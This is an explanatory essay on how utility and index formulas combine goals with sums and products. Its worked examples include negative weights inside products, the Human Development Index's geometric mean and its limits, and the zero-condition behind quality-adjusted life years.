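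This result requires the exponential form. Abbas also considers a company with a logarithmic utility for the total, log(x + βy). The company's aversion to risk in one year's profit falls as the other year's profit rises. This violates utility independence, so neither inclusive OR nor any other formula that assumes this condition can represent the company's utility.

### Shortfalls, failures and penalties

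The company's wish for no lay-offs raises the question of what NOT means in a utility function. Abbas's complement measures how far a plan falls short of the best level, so a plan that scores 0.6 for freedom from lay-offs has a complement of 0.4. A company that maximised the complement would lay off as many people as possible. Abbas uses the complement only as a step in a calculation, such as the one for the two years of profit, and calls it a disutility in the tutorial.

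Marom uses the same arithmetic to express a goal. Let L be 1 if the company lays people off and 0 if it does not. The company should then maximise the complement 1 − L, which rewards avoiding lay-offs. In Abbas's system, higher levels of every attribute are better, so freedom from lay-offs is an ordinary attribute and the formula needs no NOT.

Marom's other way of discouraging lay-offs is a negative weight, −wL, where w is positive. In a sum, it works just as well as the complement. If R is the rest of the formula, then

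R + w(1 − L) = (R − wL) + w

The two scores differ only by the constant w, so they rank all options alike, including uncertain ones.

In a product, the two formulas behave differently. R(1 − L) equals R if there are no lay-offs and 0 if there are. With a negative weight, the product is −wRL, which is 0 whenever there are no lay-offs, whatever the value of R. Multiplying by −w also reverses the ranking by RL, so the option with the lowest RL comes first.

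The table shows the effect for three invented plans, where P is the utility of profit, L is now the probability of lay-offs, and w is 1.

| Plan | P | L | P + (1 − L) | P − L | P × (1 − L) | P × (−L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Restructuring | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
| Closing down | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Steady growth scores highest under the first three formulas. Under the last, the best plan is to close the company and lay off everyone, because the minus sign negates the whole product instead of just the lay-offs. Since −PL ranks options in the same order as 1 − PL, the formula expresses NOT (profit AND lay-offs), and a company with no profit fully satisfies that condition. Two negative weights in a product cancel out, so a designer who tried to penalise both lay-offs and accidents this way would reward plans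 that caused both.

Marom's guidelines make this mistake easy. He introduces negative weights as penalties, then says that scaling a product does not change which answer is best. That is true only for positive constants, a limit he mentions elsewhere in the paper. A designer who wants a mild penalty in a product can use the factor 1 − wL, with w between 0 and 1. If w is 0.5, the score is halved when lay-offs are certain, instead of falling to zero. If w is above 1, the factor can become negative.

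The same problem can arise in Marom's mixed form, which multiplies gates by a sum. Suppose a film is certainly a romantic comedy, has a 0.2 probability of a happy ending and certainly runs for over two hours. With a penalty of 1 for length, it scores 1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.8 and ranks below a war drama that fails both gates and scores 0. With the complement, the romantic comedy scores 1 × (0.2 + 0) = 0.2 and ranks above the war drama.

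### Music and films at the same time

We can test the analogy with probability on Abbas's own example of someone who likes classical music and action films but has little desire for both at once. Suppose music and films each have a utility of 0.9, but films have a utility of only 0.1 when music is playing. The product rule gives the combination a utility of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which seems sensible.

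Utilities of 0.9 for music, 0.9 for films and 0.09 for both could not be probabilities, because two events that each have a probability of 0.9 must occur together with a probability of at least 0.8. The rule for OR therefore gives music OR films a utility of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.09 = 1.71, although the best possible outcome has a utility of 1.

The example conflicts with the assumptions of Abbas's own system, in which more of any attribute is better whatever the levels of the others. When he gives the utility of music alone, he also assumes that every other attribute is at its best level. Here that means music playing during an excellent film, which is what this person dislikes.

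Similar trouble can occur even when more is always better. A manager might give a utility of 0.9 to a slightly disappointing profit with perfect motivation, and 0.9 to a perfect profit with slightly disappointing motivation, but only 0.5 to both disappointments together. It is reasonable to tolerate one problem more easily than two, but the rule for OR gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is again impossible. Utility independence rules out such results, because the product of two utilities x and y is never below x + y − 1. The company's calculations were therefore safe, but an analyst who uses conditional utilities has to check for impossible values.

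The analogy also fits substitutes poorly. In his companion paper, Abbas treats the cross derivative of a utility function as the counterpart of a joint probability density. That derivative is negative for substitutes, but a probability density cannot be negative.

NOT offers a better way to describe the lover of music and films. Let x be 1 if music is playing and y be 1 if a film is on. The person wants music AND NOT a film, OR a film AND NOT music:

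U = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

This utility is 1 for music or a film alone and 0 for both or neither. A weighted sum ax + by can't represent this preference, even with negative weights. Music alone and a film alone are each better than nothing, so a and b must both be positive. Then a + b is greater than either weight, so the sum ranks music and a film together above each of them alone.

A product can also represent preferences for moderate amounts if its factors measure closeness to an ideal. The tutorial gives an example that Abbas developed with Howard, in which the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich depends on the thickness of the bread, the peanut butter and the jelly, and on the ratio of peanut butter to jelly. If s is an attribute's level divided by its ideal level, the attribute's factor is s(2 − s), which equals 1 − (1 − s)², or 1 minus the squared distance from the ideal. The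 factor is 0 when s is 0, rises to 1 at the ideal level and falls back to 0 at twice the ideal.

Halving only the jelly doubles the ratio of peanut butter to jelly, so the factor for the ratio falls to 0 and the sandwich is worthless. Halving both the jelly and the peanut butter keeps the ratio ideal and leaves 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the full value. Someone who is short of jelly should therefore use less peanut butter too.

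### Minimum and maximum

Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, offers other formulas for AND and OR. In *Truth as Utility*, Ruspini (1991) treats the degree to which an option satisfies a goal as such a truth value. He objects to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's earlier proposal because it uses averages, which force desirability to behave like probability. Ruspini allows a family of rules for AND, including the product and the minimum.

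With the minimum, a combination scores the same as its weakest part. Two goals each satisfied to degree 0.8 give 0.8, while the product gives 0.64. The matching rule for OR is the maximum, which also gives 0.8, while inclusive OR gives 0.96. When every input is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product and the maximum equals inclusive OR, so the truth table can't be used to choose between them.

According to Ruspini, the choice between the minimum and the product depends on what the person means. The minimum requires an option to meet a minimum standard on each goal, while the product lets more satisfaction of one goal compensate for less of another. For example, a plan that scores 0.9 on one goal and 0.5 on the other beats a plan that scores 0.6 on both under the product, 0.45 to 0.36, but loses under the minimum, 0.5 to 0.6.

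The product also depends on the number of goals. Ten goals each satisfied to a degree of 0.9 have a product of about 0.35, but their minimum is 0.9. Listing a goal twice can lower the product but doesn't change the minimum. The minimum and maximum also give equivalent forms of the company's aim the same score. The plan that keeps most of the staff scores 0.6 on both motivation AND (no lay-offs OR profit) and its longer version.

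However, the minimum rises only if the weakest part improves. If the company wants motivation, profit and no lay-offs, the plan scores 0.5 because that is its score for profit. Raising motivation from 0.8 to 1, or preventing all lay-offs, would not raise the plan's score. The minimum and maximum also break some laws of logic. A statement OR its own negation should always be true, but for a truth value of 0.6 the maximum gives only 0.6. Inclusive OR gives 0.76 if the two are treated as independent.

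When the numbers are probabilities, as in the film recommender, the choice between the product and the minimum is a factual one. The product is correct if the two genres are independent, and the minimum is correct only if the less likely genre never occurs without the other.

An analyst can test the minimum as a utility function with the gambles that Keeney used for the blood bank. Suppose a director's utility is the smaller of the utilities of profit and motivation, each scaled from 0 to 1. With perfect motivation, a coin toss between the worst and best profit has an expected utility of 0.5, so it is as good as a guaranteed profit with a utility of 0.5. If motivation has a utility of only 0.5, the best profit gives an overall utility of 0.5, so the same coin toss has an expected utility of 0.25 and is as good as a guaranteed profit with a utility of 0.25. The guaranteed profit that the director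 would accept in place of the coin toss (the certainty equivalent) therefore depends on motivation. This violates utility independence, so none of Keeney's formulas can represent these preferences.

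## The Human Development Index and why weights cancel in a product

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses arithmetic similar to the earlier formulas to compare countries. Its Human Development Index (HDI), which dates from 1990, combines health, education and income into a number between 0 and 1. According to Klugman and Kovacevic's *Measuring Wellbeing* (2011), the index came from a group of scholars led by the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who were dissatisfied with income per person as the standard measure of development. In the 2026 edition, Iceland scores highest, at 0.975, and South Sudan lowest, at 0.410, according to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026).

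The HDI is a social index that only has to rank countries and track their progress from known figures. It is not a utility function over lotteries. UNDP did not derive it from choices between gambles, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of the best outcome. The HDI's formula still determines how large a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another, and UNDP changed this trade-off in 2010 by replacing a sum with a product.

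### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current method. It uses four measures, each with a lower and an upper limit.

| Measure | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Expected schooling for a child starting school (years) | 0 | 18 |
| Mean schooling of adults aged 25 and over (years) | 0 | 15 |
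| National income per person (dollars, adjusted for prices) | 100 | 75,000 |

The limits put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

Index = (actual value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For income, UNDP first takes the logarithm of all three numbers, because an extra dollar does less for people who are already rich. It averages the two schooling indices to get one for education. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three results, which is the cube root of their product:

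HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, so its health index was 40.8/65, or 0.628. Its education index was 0.396 and its income index was 0.550. The product of the three indices is 0.137, and its cube root gives an HDI of 0.515. The cube root keeps the score on the same scale as the indices but doesn't change a country's rank, because a larger product always has a larger cube root.

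### The change in 2010

Before 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three indices. That formula would give Benin 0.525 on the 2023 figures. The arithmetic mean treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a country can offset any loss in the health index with an equal gain in the education index. The old HDI already used the logarithm of income, so this equal trade-off applied to the income index, not to dollars.

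UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) illustrates the difference with three sets of scores.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean penalises uneven development. UNDP argues that human development means the freedom to live a life that is long, healthy and creative, not just one of the three. This is an AND rather than an OR, although the geometric mean is less strict than an AND of yes-or-no conditions. It lies between the arithmetic mean, which lets a gain in one dimension fully compensate for a loss in another, and the minimum, which allows no compensation. Klugman and Kovacevic, then at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, call it a compromise. They write that schooling has little relevance to someone who is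 starving, but that education or money can help a disabled person find other ways to communicate.

Francisco Rodríguez, the office's head of research at the time, defended the change in a reply to critics, *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*. He argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than it did before. The geometric mean reflects this because a gain of 0.1 in the health index adds more to the HDI when health is low, whereas under the arithmetic mean it adds the same amount at any level of health.

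Because UNDP treats the countries' figures as certain, the change had the same effect on rankings as taking the logarithm of each index and adding the results. The logarithm rises more steeply near 0 than near 1, so a country's weakest dimension gained importance.

The new formula lowered the scores of unevenly developed countries most, but UNDP says its effect on the rankings was moderate. Rodríguez reports that sub-Saharan Africa's average score was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

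### Why a constant cancels in a product

Klugman and Kovacevic give another reason for the geometric mean, which is that its rankings do not depend on the scale of each dimension. The proof takes one line. Suppose each option has scores x and y on two objectives, and an analyst multiplies y by a positive constant c. The product becomes

x × (cy) = c × (xy)

This multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the ranking cannot change, even for lotteries.

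Multiplying y by a constant c changes the sum x + y to x + cy. A gain of one unit in y then makes up for a loss of c units in x instead of one. In a sum, the constant is therefore an exchange rate between the objectives, and changing it can change which option is best.

Consider two options, A = (0.8, 0.3) and B = (0.5, 0.5). The table shows how three changes affect their scores.

| Change | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum prefers | Product for A | Product for B | Product prefers |
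|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.0 | A | 0.24 | 0.25 | B |
| Double the second objective | 1.4 | 1.5 | B | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| Add 0.2 to the second objective | 1.3 | 1.2 | A | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| Square the first objective | 0.94 | 0.75 | A | 0.192 | 0.125 | A |

When objectives are added, the ranking of two options depends on the differences between their scores. If A is ahead by 0.3 on the first objective and B is ahead by 0.2 on the second, A has the higher sum. Doubling the second objective increases B's lead there to 0.4, which gives B the higher sum, and multiplying it by any constant above 1.5 would also put B ahead.

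When options are ranked by a product, only the ratios between their scores matter. A's first score is 1.6 times B's, while B's second score is 1.67 times A's, so B wins narrowly. Doubling both second scores doubles both products but leaves the ranking unchanged, because the ratio between the second scores is still 1.67. A designer therefore can't make the second objective count more by doubling it inside a product.

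### Exponents and shifts

Squaring the first objective raises A's advantage there from a ratio of 1.6 to one of 2.56, which easily outweighs B's 1.67. Exponents are the weights of a product, as its logarithm makes clear:

log(xᵃyᵇ) = a·log x + b·log y

After taking logarithms, the exponents a and b are the coefficients of a sum. They determine how percentage changes trade off, since a 1% rise in x raises the product by about a% and a 1% rise in y raises it by about b%. If the exponent on the second objective is 1, A scores higher than B once the exponent on the first exceeds about 1.09.

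The HDI gives each dimension an exponent of 1/3, so a 1% fall in any of the three indices lowers the HDI by the same amount. UNDP describes the equal weighting as a normative judgement that the dimensions are equally important. A government that wanted health to count twice as much as each of the others could use an exponent of 1/2 for health and 1/4 for each of the others, but doubling the health index would not change its relative weight.

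Multiplying all the exponents by the same positive number, as the cube root does, preserves the ranking of outcomes that are known for sure, but like taking logarithms, it can change the ranking of gambles.

Adding a constant to an objective has the opposite pattern from multiplying it. In a sum, it adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking stays the same. In a product,

x × (y + s) = xy + s·x

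and the extra term, s·x, gives credit for the first objective alone. Adding 0.2 to the second objective in the table reduces B's advantage there from a ratio of 1.67 to one of 1.4, which is below A's 1.6. A shift of just 0.034 would be enough to make A win. A designer who multiplies scores must therefore know where each scale starts, while one who adds them must know how long each unit is.

### Upper and lower limits in the country rankings

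The upper limit for life expectancy appears only in the denominator of the health index. Raising it from 85 to 100 changes the denominator from 65 to 80, which multiplies every country's health index by 65/80. This constant cancels when countries are compared, so their ranking stays the same. The lower limit also appears in the numerator, where changing it adds or subtracts a constant that doesn't cancel. UNDP also concludes that changing a maximum alters the scores but not the ranking, while changing a minimum affects comparisons between countries.

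Türkiye and Kuwait are next to each other in UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025). Kuwait has a higher life expectancy (80.4 years, compared with 77.2) and a higher income, but Türkiye does better on schooling. The table shows their scores recalculated with different limits for life expectancy.

| Limits for life expectancy | Türkiye | Kuwait | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 85 | 0.853 | 0.852 | Türkiye |
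| 20 to 100 | 0.796 | 0.795 | Türkiye |
| 40 to 85 | 0.836 | 0.842 | Kuwait |

With a lower limit of 20 years, Kuwait's score for health is 60.4/57.2, or 1.06 times Türkiye's. With a lower limit of 40, it is 40.4/37.2, or 1.09 times Türkiye's. The gap is 3.2 years in both cases, but raising the limit makes it a larger proportion of the years above the limit.

Under the old arithmetic mean, the upper limit could change the ranking too. Using the same table's figures, Antigua and Barbuda would score 0.850 and Seychelles 0.848. Raising the upper limit to 100 makes each year of life expectancy count for less, which lowers Antigua and Barbuda's score more because its life expectancy is higher. The scores become 0.795 and 0.797, and Seychelles moves ahead. The geometric mean puts Antigua and Barbuda first with either limit.

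A 2003 Colombian report, described in UNDP's training material, shows how an upper limit can act as a hidden weight in a sum. The report added a fourth dimension to the index, based on the homicide rate, and took a simple average. It set the maximum at 85 homicides per 100,000 people for international comparisons, but lowered it to 20 for comparing regions within Colombia, so that the differences would show up better. Life expectancy was scaled from 25 to 85 years. With the higher maximum, one more homicide per 100,000 people therefore lowered a region's index as much as losing 60/85, or about 0.7, years of life expectancy. With the lower maximum, it lowered the index as much as losing 3 years, so the change more than quadrupled the weight on homicide.

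The lower limits of the global index need better reasons than its upper ones, because in a product, changing a lower limit can alter the ranking. UNDP tries to set the lower limits at "natural zeros", levels at which a dimension contributes nothing. It justifies 20 years for life expectancy with historical evidence that no country in the 20th century fell below it. The limit for income, which was 163 dollars in 2010 and is now 100, is harder to defend.

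### Where constants matter again

Upper limits do not always cancel in the HDI. UNDP caps income at 75,000 dollars, and nine countries exceeded this in 2023. Raising the limit would count more of their income, so their ranks could change.

Education is another exception because it is a sum inside the product. In 2010 UNDP also used a geometric mean for the two schooling measures, but it now averages them. Its reasoning is that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children through school, so children's progress should be able to compensate for adults' lack of schooling. With upper limits of 18 years for expected schooling and 15 for mean schooling, one year of mean schooling is worth 1.2 years of expected schooling.

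Suppose one country has 18 years of expected schooling and 6 of mean schooling, while another has 12 and 11. Both have an education index of 0.7. If UNDP raised the upper limit for mean schooling from 15 to 20, their indices would become 0.65 and 0.61, and the first country would rank higher if the two were otherwise alike.

Marom is therefore right that weights are most meaningful in formulas that contain sums. Weights can be safely ignored in products only when the whole formula is a single product. If a designer adds products together, a constant on one of them changes its importance relative to the others. The formula xy + s·x from the previous example is a sum of two products, and the size of s determines whether A or B scores higher. In Marom's mixed form, a constant on a gate cancels because it multiplies the whole score, but a constant on one quality contributor does not cancel. Keeney's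 scaling constants also matter because his multiplicative form contains sums.

A factor also has to be the same for every option before it can cancel. UNDP publishes a version of the HDI adjusted for inequality, which multiplies each dimension's index by a complement, 1 − A. Here A measures inequality among a country's people in that dimension. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount, and otherwise it is the percentage by which the geometric mean across people falls short of the arithmetic mean. For India, Rediff gives inequalities of 15.1% in life expectancy, 36.9% in education and 36.1% in income. The combined factor is

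(0.849 × 0.631 × 0.639)^(1/3) = 0.70

which lowers India's HDI from 0.700 to 0.490. The global average loss is 21.5%, so the adjustment can change India's position relative to other countries.

UNDP acknowledges that this version misses overlapping inequalities. It measures inequality separately in each dimension, so a country where the same people are ill, unschooled and poor can score the same as one where different people have each of these problems. The separate figures don't show how much the problems overlap, just as separate probabilities for comedy and romance don't determine the probability of both.

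Constants also matter when someone compares a product with a fixed number. UNDP classes development as "high" if the HDI is at least 0.700. India reached that level for the first time in the 2026 report, ranking 127th of 193. If the upper limit for life expectancy were 100 years, India's score would be about 0.65. Its rank would be the same, but it would still be in the "medium" group unless UNDP also moved the threshold.

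### The value of an extra year of life

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates that the new product created. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 report, the amount was 0.51 dollars a year, less than 0.3% of its average income. It was 5.51 dollars for Liberia and about 9,000 dollars, or roughly a tenth of income, in the richest countries.

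Zimbabwe's Human Development Index would rise if its government shortened people's lives by a year but raised incomes by 52 cents. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

The formula shows where these figures come from. Let L be life expectancy, y income and m the lower limit for income. An extra year raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of its current level, and an extra dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(y·ln(y/m)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Equal percentage changes count equally in the geometric mean, so

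Value of a year = y·ln(y/m) / (L − 20)

The upper limits have cancelled, but both lower limits remain. As income approaches its lower limit m, the logarithm approaches 0, and so does the value of a year of life. In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe had an income of roughly 176 dollars and a life expectancy of roughly 47. With the lower limit of 163 dollars then in use, the formula gives a value of about 50 cents for a year of life. With the current limit of 100 dollars, it would give about 3.70 dollars, more than seven times as much.

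Under the arithmetic mean with the 2010 limits, a year of life expectancy would be worth about 10% of income in every country. The geometric mean multiplies that value by the ratio of the country's income index to its health index. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries, so nearly all of them had a lower income index than health index. In the ratio of 17,000, differences in income account for a factor of 460, which the old formula would also have produced, and the geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of about 37.

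Rodríguez replied that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning the opportunities people have to lead lives they value, and not a utility function or a social welfare function. On this view, the figures compare how much income and health each contribute to people's capabilities, rather than putting a price on life. Income contributes far more in a poor country, where it buys food and shelter, than in a rich one. He also argued that any formula with imperfect substitution will favour the dimension in which a country is doing worst, and that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for rejecting this principle.

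Ravallion answered that any composite index has trade-offs, whatever its makers call it. He argued in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that someone who doesn't care about trade-offs has no reason to care about substitution, which is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that perfect substitution was a flaw in the old index, but denied that fixing it required these values.

Ravallion is more convincing on this point. Governments and newspapers treat a higher HDI as progress, so it matters which changes raise it. Rodríguez's principle explains why income should count for more in Zimbabwe, but not why a year of life should be worth 50 cents instead of 4 dollars. That difference depends on where UNDP set the lower limit for income. UNDP now justifies a low limit on the grounds that official figures miss much of what people in very poor economies grow or make for themselves, so an income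 index close to 0 can reflect missing data as well as real deprivation.

The lower limit of 100 dollars has reduced the problem for countries well above it. Benin's figures for 2023 give a value of about 340 dollars for a year of life, or 9% of its income per person. The value would still fall towards 0 as a country's measured income approached 100 dollars.

Ravallion proposed an index by Satya Chakravarty instead, which raises each dimension's score to a power between 0 and 1 and then adds the results. An improvement still raises the index more when the score is low, but a score near 0 in one dimension no longer makes the others count for almost nothing. However, the upper limits act as weights again because the formula is a sum. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more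 sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the competing formulas largely agree on the order of countries, so the choice may make little difference to most countries' positions.

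## Quality-adjusted life years and the zero point of a product

UNDP had to choose the lower limits of the HDI, but some quantities, such as the time a patient has left to live, have a natural zero. Health economists multiply this time by the quality of the patient's health to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which they use to compare treatments and to judge whether their benefits justify their cost.

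Quality is 1 for full health and 0 for a state that is as good as being dead, so a year in full health is one QALY and a year at a quality of 0.7 is 0.7 QALYs. If a patient's health changes over time, analysts work out the QALYs for each period and add them:

QALYs = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …

Suppose a patient must choose between an operation with a slow recovery and a drug with lasting side effects.

| Treatment | Health afterwards | QALYs |
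|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 year at 0.5, then 9 years at 0.9 | 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6 |
| Drug | 12 years at 0.7 | 8.4 |

The drug gives two more years of life, but the operation gives slightly more QALYs. The formula multiplies time by quality within each period, then adds the periods together. A period needs both time and quality to add anything, but good years can make up for bad ones. If the patient spent the year after the operation at a quality of 0, that year would add nothing, and the total would fall to 8.1. If the formula multiplied the periods together instead, that one year would make the total 0.

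When QALYs are added across periods, the order of the periods doesn't affect the total. Five years at 0.9 followed by five at 0.5 give 7 QALYs, and so do the same periods in reverse, although a patient might much prefer improvement to decline. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) suggests that adding may be the most questionable assumption behind QALYs. Its results concern the product, so it considers only patients who live for T years in a single health state Q and then die.

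### When no time is left

The blood bank formula had separate terms for shortage and outdating, so it gave credit for success on one even when the other was at its worst. QALYs have no separate terms for years and health, because zero years in perfect health and zero years in severe pain are the same outcome, immediate death. Miyamoto and colleagues define the zero-condition as the requirement that all health states are equally good when the duration is zero. They argue that nobody's preferences about health could violate it.

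The zero-condition rules out a sum. If utility were one number for quality plus another for duration, the number for quality would remain when the duration was zero, so dying now in good health would be better than dying now in bad health.

The zero-condition is weaker in one respect than Abbas's attribute dominance, which gives an outcome the lowest possible utility if any attribute is at its worst. The zero-condition only requires all outcomes with no time left to have the same utility, and other outcomes can be worse.

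To get a product, Miyamoto and colleagues add an independence condition on duration, which they call standard gamble invariance. Suppose a patient in good health considers 10 more years for certain as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 20 years and a 0.4 chance of immediate death. If the patient instead had chronic pain under either option, the probability of 20 years that made the two options equally attractive should still be 0.6. The condition must hold for all durations and all health states except those as good as death, in which the patient doesn't care how long they live.

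The derivation resembles the one for the blood bank but is shorter:

1. Let W(T) be the utility of T years in full health, on a scale where W(0) = 0.
2. In any other state Q, the patient is indifferent between the same certain durations and gambles as in full health. The utility of duration in that state must therefore be a multiple of W plus a constant, so U(Q, T) = V(Q)·W(T) + A(Q).
3. When T is 0, this leaves U(Q, 0) = A(Q). By the zero-condition, it must equal the utility of zero years in full health, which is 0. So A(Q) = 0 for every state.

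The result is a pure product:

U(Q, T) = V(Q)·W(T)

The converse also holds, because anyone with this utility function satisfies both conditions. Miyamoto and colleagues prove that, for a product of n attributes, it is enough that all but one have a zero of this kind and pass the gamble test. Unlike Keeney's theorem for the airport, theirs requires no tests on pairs of attributes. An attribute has this kind of zero if it has a level at which nothing else about the outcome matters. A designer can often check this with a moment's thought.

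### Linear time and exponents

W can still be a curve, so ordinary QALYs also assume risk neutrality about length of life, which means that a gamble on duration is as good as living for its average duration for certain. W is then a straight line through zero, and setting V to 1 for full health gives U = V(Q)·T. Someone who is risk neutral in every health state passes the test of standard gamble invariance. For example, the probability that makes 10 years as good as a gamble between 20 years and immediate death is 0.5 in every health state.

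Raising duration to a power r changes the attitude to risk. The table shows how a patient in full health would value a coin toss between 20 years and immediate death.

| Exponent r | Utility of the coin toss | Equally good certain duration | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ½ × 20^0.5 = 2.24 | 5 years | Averse |
| 1 | ½ × 20 = 10 | 10 years | Neutral |
| 2 | ½ × 20² = 200 | 14.1 years | Seeking |

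The certain durations are the same in any state with positive quality, because V(Q) multiplies both options and cancels. Suppose a patient can choose between 8 years for certain and an operation with the same odds and outcomes as this coin toss, and quality of life is the same either way. The operation has the higher expected value in ordinary QALYs, but a patient whose exponent is 0.5 should refuse it.

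The exponent also affects how analysts should measure quality. In the time trade-off method, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, 10 years in a given state. If the answer is 7, they give the state a quality of 0.7. This only works if the person would accept the same proportion at every duration, such as 14 healthy years in place of 20 in that state. Miyamoto and colleagues explain that in 1980 Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein combined this assumption with utility independence in both directions to show that W must be a power of T.

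In this model, the utility of living T years in a health state is V·T^r, where V is 1 for full health. If 10 years in a state are as good as 7 in full health, then V × 10^r = 7^r, so V = 0.7^r. This makes V 0.7 when r is 1 and about 0.84 when r is 0.5. The utility V·T^r equals (0.7T)^r, which ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as 0.7T. For a patient who stays in one state, the exponent therefore affects only choices between gambles.

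Discounting is another way to curve W. *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life Questionnaire* multiplies quality by the present value of the years lived, so that later years can count for less. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, 10 years are worth about 8.0 times as much as the first year alone, and 20 years about 12.8 times as much, so doubling the length of life from 10 to 20 years raises its utility by only 60%.

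### States worse than death

Some people consider certain states, such as constant severe pain, worse than being dead. These states have a negative quality in the product. At a quality of −0.4, one year is worth −0.4 QALYs and ten years are worth −4, so each additional year lowers the total.

People who prefer longer lives in good health states but shorter ones in bad health states violate ordinary utility independence, which allows only positive multipliers. Standard gamble invariance allows this reversal of preference because it concerns only indifference between options. Multiplying two utilities by −0.4 reverses their order if they differ, but leaves them equal if they were equal before.

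The attitude to risk also reverses when quality is negative. With an exponent of 0.5, a patient in good health prefers 10 certain years to a coin toss between 0 and 20. At a quality of −0.4, the certain 10 years have a utility of −0.4 × 3.16 = −1.26 and the coin toss has −0.4 × 2.24 = −0.89, so the same patient prefers the coin toss. Miyamoto and colleagues note that this pattern agrees with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people tend to avoid risks with gains and seek them with losses.

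The zero of the quality scale is the point at which life is exactly as good as death, not the worst state of health. Single-attribute utilities are usually scaled so that the worst level is 0, but that would be a mistake here. Suppose the worst state has a quality of −0.5. Moving it to 0 while keeping full health at 1 changes a quality of −0.4 to about 0.07. Ten years in that state would then be worth about 0.7 QALYs instead of −4, and maximizing QALYs would mean prolonging a life that the patient considers worse than death.

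This zero is harder to measure than the zero of duration. The ordinary time trade-off fails for states worse than death, because no length of life in full health is as bad as ten years in one of them. For these states, researchers use lead-time time trade-off, which puts some years in full health before the bad state. For example, if 10 years in full health followed by 10 in the bad state are as good as 6 years in full health, then 10 + 10V = 6 and V = −0.4. This calculation adds the two periods, so it relies on the assumption that Miyamoto and colleagues trust least. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* adapts the method to allow for people's attitudes to losses and future time.

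Researchers can also misplace the zero if people treat the choice between living and dying differently from other choices. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) warn in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that the usual statistical assumptions about such choices are false for at least some people, which can put the estimated qualities in the wrong place relative to death.

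### Allowing preferences to reverse

Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, weakened utility independence to allow preferences to reverse. Under generalised utility independence, changing the fixed levels of the other attributes can leave a person's preferences among lotteries over an attribute unchanged, reverse all of them, or make the person indifferent between all the lotteries, as when quality is 0. It can't change some preferences and not others.

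In the blood bank formula U(x, y) = g(y) + f(y)·u₁(x), the multiplier f(y) can then be positive or negative. If the condition holds for each attribute separately, the result is the multilinear form. If it also holds for groups of attributes, only a sum or Keeney's multiplicative form is possible. If the zero-condition holds too, only the pure product is possible.

Fishburn and Keeney also proved that a utility function with neither an upper nor a lower limit must either be a sum or reverse the person's preferences over some attributes. In the multiplicative form, 1 + kU is a product with one factor, 1 + k·kᵢuᵢ, for each attribute. If every factor stays positive, so does 1 + kU, which keeps U above −1/k when k is positive and below −1/k when k is negative. U can therefore be unlimited in both directions only if some factor can change sign, and when that factor is negative, preferences over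 the other attributes reverse. These limits don't apply to a sum, because its k is 0.

QALYs reverse preferences over duration, and they are unlimited in both directions if duration is unlimited. A designer who wants a multiplicative utility without these reversals has to accept a limit on how good or how bad an outcome can be.

### Two negative factors

Products have a more serious fault when both factors can be negative, because two negative factors give a positive product. Suppose that without treatment a patient can expect to live 10 years at a quality of 0.8, or 8 QALYs. An analyst might measure the improvement from treatment by multiplying the change in quality by the change in years.

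| Treatment | Quality | Years | QALYs | Change in QALYs | Product of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 15 | 15 | +7 | 0.2 × 5 = +1 |
| B | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | −3 | 0.2 × (−5) = −1 |
| C | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | −5 | (−0.2) × (−5) = +1 |

Treatment C makes the patient's life both shorter and worse, yet it gets the same score as A, which improves both. It also scores higher than B, even though B gives better quality and the same length of life. The analyst has moved the zeros to a quality of 0.8 and a duration of 10 years, but each attribute still matters when the other is at its new zero. Multiplying the actual quality by the actual duration and then subtracting 8 gives the correct changes.

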